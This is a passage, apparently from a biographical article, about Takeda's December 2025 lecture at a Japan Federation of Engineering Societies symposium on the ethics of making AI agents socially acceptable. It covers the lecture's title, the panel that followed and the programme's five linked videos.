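Takeda gave a more general lecture on 8 December 2025, at a symposium on the ethics of making AI agents socially acceptable. The programme of the Japan Federation of Engineering Societies lists its title as "How AI and humans should relate to each other in a society with AI". He then joined a panel with the other two lecturers. The programme has no abstract, but it links to five videos, the same number as the opening address, the three lectures and the panel. Like Article 9, the title concerns the place of AI in human society, but it does not show whether Takeda discussed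 the article or his work on the committee.
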